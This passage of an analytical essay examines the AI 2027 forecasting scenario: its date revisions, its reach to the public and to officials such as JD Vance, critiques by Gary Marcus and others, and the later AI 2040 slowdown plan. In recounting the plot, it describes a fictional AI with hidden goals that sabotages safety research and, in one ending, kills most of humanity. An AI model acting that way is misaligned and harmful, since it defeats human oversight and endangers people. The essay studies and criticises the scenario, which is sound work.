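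The direction of the changes is also a problem. Forecasters should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they should already have made it. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that private information would probably move him to earlier dates within a few months, but he left his median unchanged. All three revisions in 2026 then went the same way. This suggests that the forecasters reacted too slowly to evidence they already had, which is a different fault from changing their minds too easily.

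Their latest forecast is at least easy to check, since it will have failed if no company has a SAR by the end of 2027 and nobody has substantially slowed development. But Lifland and colleagues also urge companies to pause or slow down, and if companies do, no one will be able to score the forecast.

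## How AI 2027 reached the public and policymakers

Most people who have heard of *AI 2027* encountered it as a story or a video with a year in the title, and few of them know how often its forecasters have changed their predicted dates.

### The audience

In the first few weeks after AI 2027's release on April 3, 2025, almost a million people visited its website, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. These figures come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, which also lists interviews with the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

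AI 2027 reached its largest known audience through a film by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The group released it on YouTube in 2025 and expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, or about nine and a half minutes per view, which is 29 percent of the film's length. Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, reported that it had passed 10 million views by March.

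Staff at 80,000 Hours wrote that they had no good data on who was watching the film or whether it changed anyone's behavior. They guessed that an hour of watching was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading their website. By that guess, the 1.4 million hours of viewing were worth between about 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading.

The number of people who read the scenario itself is also uncertain. In their introduction to a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox wrote that millions had read it. The team's funding page, AI Futures Project (2025), reports about a million unique visitors, some of whom must have left after the first screen.

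### Vance and other officials

The best-documented reader in government is US Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, asked Vance about AI. According to the transcript in thezvi's *AI #117*, Vance replied, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name the paper, but Axios' *First look* (2026) and others took it to be *AI 2027*.

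Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, took this as an encouraging sign that Vance might accept a pause if China joined. But in the same interview Vance expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and worried more about teenagers' attachment to chatbots. He evidently took the scenario seriously but did not accept its timetable.

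Members of Congress also began to discuss superintelligence that spring. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announcing a bill to require that advanced AI be aligned with human values, at a June 2025 hearing on competition with China. Representative Jill Tokuda asked a witness about the existential threat from superintelligence. Neither quoted remark mentions *AI 2027*, so the remarks show that interest was growing but don't explain why.

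The team also worked directly with officials. By 2025 it had run about 35 tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president or the head of an AI company. It planned several in Washington for senior officials. Two participants said the exercise had led them to change careers, and donors gave the project about $4.5 million by September 2025. These career changes and donations are the clearest decisions connected with the team's work, and no government made any of them. As with the global models of the 1970s, there is much stronger evidence that the work drew attention than that it influenced policy.

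### How the story and the simulations fit together

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its AI systems become good at coding in 2026, and early in 2027 China steals the best one. By the end of that year, AI has gone from automating coding to surpassing the best humans at every cognitive task. OpenBrain's staff see signs that an AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humanity survives.

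*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has a panel of numerical forecasts beside the text. One early chart compares the training computation of two real systems, GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 operations) and GPT-4 (2 × 10^25), with that of an invented one, OpenBrain's "Agent-1" (4 × 10^27). Supplements explain the forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the AI's goals. In the introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their "best guess" and say that it is not a recommendation, because "[o]ur goal is predictive accuracy."

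Lifland told AXRP that the simulations mostly had not produced the dates in the story. When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work was 2027. He reasoned that AI already did most things well except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train it for those. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but shifting the whole plot by a year would have taken a lot of work. The team wrote the timelines and takeoff supplements late, mainly to explain its reasoning, although the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing between milestones. The forecast of computing power came earlier, and its numbers went directly into the story.

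The date in the scenario rested on Kokotajlo's judgment, so errors in the timelines model have limited bearing on the scenario, although fixing them moved the model's median by months or years. For the same reason, the model gave that date less independent support than the model's place on the website suggested.

On November 22, 2025, the team added a statement to the website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was only the most likely single year and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later years, 2027 is the most likely year. But there is an 80 percent chance that superhuman AI doesn't arrive in 2027, and the median is the end of 2029. Lifland said that the title had drawn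 more attention to the exact year than the team anticipated.

The authors also gave low odds to some of the most vivid details. They put the chance that the AI would have the particular goals they gave it at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Lifland thinks it less likely than not that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, and many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. He defended the detail by arguing that vague statements are more likely to be true but less useful.

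### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argued that the scenario relies on narrative technique rather than forecasting. He pointed out that the text rarely explains how each AI leads to the next. Agent-2, for example, improves because data centers full of its copies produce training data day and night. Developers know how to check such data in mathematics and coding, but not in most other fields. Where a technical explanation is needed, the story often moves to a meeting with the president. Marcus found the timelines supplement thoughtful but thought it showed only that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027.

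He also tried to estimate the odds. If the story needs eight independent developments and each has a 5 percent chance, the chance of all eight is

0.05^8 ≈ 4 × 10^−11,

or about 4 in 100 billion. This calculation is weak, because the steps depend on one another. An AI that is excellent at AI research makes a better successor much more likely. If each step had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the total would be 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. Any detailed account of the next decade, including one in which little changes, also becomes very improbable if someone multiplies enough of its details together.

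His objection about persuasion is stronger, and some of the evidence for it comes from the scenario's supporters. Lifland said that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument. Staff at 80,000 Hours attributed their film's success partly to its story, cinematic look, emotional ending and "credibility signals", none of which makes the forecast more likely to be right.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argued in their introduction that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. They cited a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, which anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. They have also graded the first part of *AI 2027* against events.

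In 2025 Marcus also forecast little chance of AI agents that truly advanced AI research by the end of the year, and he expected the scenario's timeline to be wrong by years if not decades. If METR is right that AI caused more than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, such agents, the first step in the scenario that he considered unlikely, arrived less than a year after the scenario placed them.

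But grading comes too late to help someone who must decide now whether to believe a scenario. So far it has mainly covered benchmarks, revenue and computing power, the parts closest to existing trends. The plot depends mostly on the theft of the model, the AI's hidden goals and the committee's vote, which no one can grade yet.

The team also offered bets. Diego Basch staked $100 against the team's $100 that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Lifland's overall median was 2030, so by his forecast the team was more likely to lose than win. Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than the 2021 scenario, a bet that makes sense only for someone at least 89 percent sure. The team joked in its post that it was "basically giving money away" to him.

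Publishing the supplements let critics argue about numbers instead of prose. Steve Newman noticed that the takeoff forecast compresses about a century of research at the normal pace into roughly a year. If even 5 of those 100 years go to work that AI cannot speed up, the process takes at least five years. Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best researchers at every task could speed up all of the work, and that the only serious obstacle would be a shortage of computing power for experiments. The disagreement then depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and computation, which researchers can try to measure.

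### Reactions that the story leaves out

Some critics asked how the world would respond while all this was happening. A blogger called Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. In its post on the reactions, the AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen. If three such shocks each have a 30 percent chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is

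1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66 percent.

Each shock is unlikely enough for a writer to leave it out of the most probable story, but a story with no shocks is also improbable. The authors gave this as one reason their medians were later than 2027.

Anton Leicht argued that progress would slow as AI became more important, because companies would use more of their computers to serve customers and the public would turn against the technology. The AI 2027 team replied that the intelligence explosion in their scenario takes about a year and happens mostly out of public view, before such reactions can build up. They predicted that only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polling.

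The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that US tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data center by 15 to 17 percent. The AI 2027 team replied that the computation used for the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, growth makes up for a 17 percent cost increase in about six weeks. The argument works for any one-time cost increase but not for a policy that lowers the growth rate itself, such as a deliberate slowdown.

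The story includes people who react, since its plot depends on a leak and a vote. The timelines simulation does not model such reactions and assumes that nobody slows down on purpose. Lifland said the team had tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown, so that survival would depend less on luck, but could not make the international politics seem realistic.

### When a warning succeeds

In July 2026 the team published that longer slowdown as a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious research. According to the AI Futures Project's summary on its donation page, the plan has companies make all AI research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and the two countries can each destroy the other's computing capacity. Lawfare described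 the method as "scenario scrutiny", or testing a policy by working out in detail how it would unfold. Lifland called the new scenario at least partly prescriptive, because it shows the US government acting as the authors hope it will.

The team therefore publishes forecasts that assume no slowdown while campaigning for a slowdown. The two are consistent, just as a doctor can predict what will happen without treatment and then recommend treatment, but the combination makes the forecasts hard to judge.

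Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2029 if nobody interfered, but governments would delay it until 2040 if they believed it was less than five years away. If a forecaster convinces them it will arrive in 2029, they delay it and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster anticipates the delay and predicts 2040 instead, governments have no reason to act, so superintelligence arrives in 2029 and the forecast is wrong again. Any single date that governments believe will therefore be wrong, but the conditional forecast "2029, unless governments step in" is correct either way.

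Nobody can fully check a conditional forecast once governments have stepped in, though observers can still check whether AI was on schedule up to that point. They also need to know beforehand what counts as a deliberate slowdown, or a forecaster could blame a missed date on any chip shortage or cautious product launch. Basch's bet, as the team described it, makes no exception for a deliberate slowdown, so he would win even if governments halted AI research in 2027.

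Marcus argued that *AI 2027* was speeding up the race it was meant to slow, because predictions of imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money and a plot about Chinese theft encourages hawks in both countries. Vance's fear of pausing while China continued is consistent with the point about hawks, but US officials had worried about Chinese technology for years before the scenario came out.

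By late 2026 some companies and legislators were considering limits on AI. On November 30, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One could also restrict how fast capabilities grow, but none is law. The OpenAI proposal came in the same month that METR reported AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so its timing is not evidence that AI 2027, published in April 2025, prompted it.

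### Standards for models used in policy

OTA's 1982 advice on global models was to state assumptions, measure uncertainty and have outsiders check the results. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues set out more recent standards in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (*Nature*, 2020), published during the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments were relying heavily on epidemic models. They ask modelers to examine their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, match a model to its purpose, consider the harm that numbers can do, and admit what they don't know. The table applies these standards to the April 2025 version of *AI 2027*.

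| Standard | Where *AI 2027* met it | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Monte Carlo runs, two methods and separate results for each forecaster | The 10 percent reduction in each doubling time had no range |
| Complexity | A short program that outsiders could run | A story far more detailed than any of the models |
| Purpose | Separate sections for forecasts and narrative | A goal of accuracy, with a form chosen partly to persuade |
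| Effects of numbers | Ranges that run past 2050 | A single year in the title, and a curve that no run of the model had produced |
| Ignorance | An introduction that calls the task "impossible" | No explanation of the likeliest year and the medians until November |

Saltelli and colleagues want modelers to vary all uncertain assumptions at once, including the mathematical relationships. *AI 2027* came closer to this than World3 because its runs used randomly chosen growth curves of different shapes, although only one of those curves sped up.

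From the start, anyone could download the code and check AI 2027's calculations, which World3's first readers could not do. More than 100 people had commented on drafts of the scenario and the team had held about 25 tabletop exercises, yet the April version still contained the errors that titotal's critique identified.

Outside critics can review a model only after it is published. Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027, and the critique that exposed its most serious errors came out in June. The independent institute that the Office of Technology Assessment described in 1982 could have run the code backwards in time before any official saw the results.
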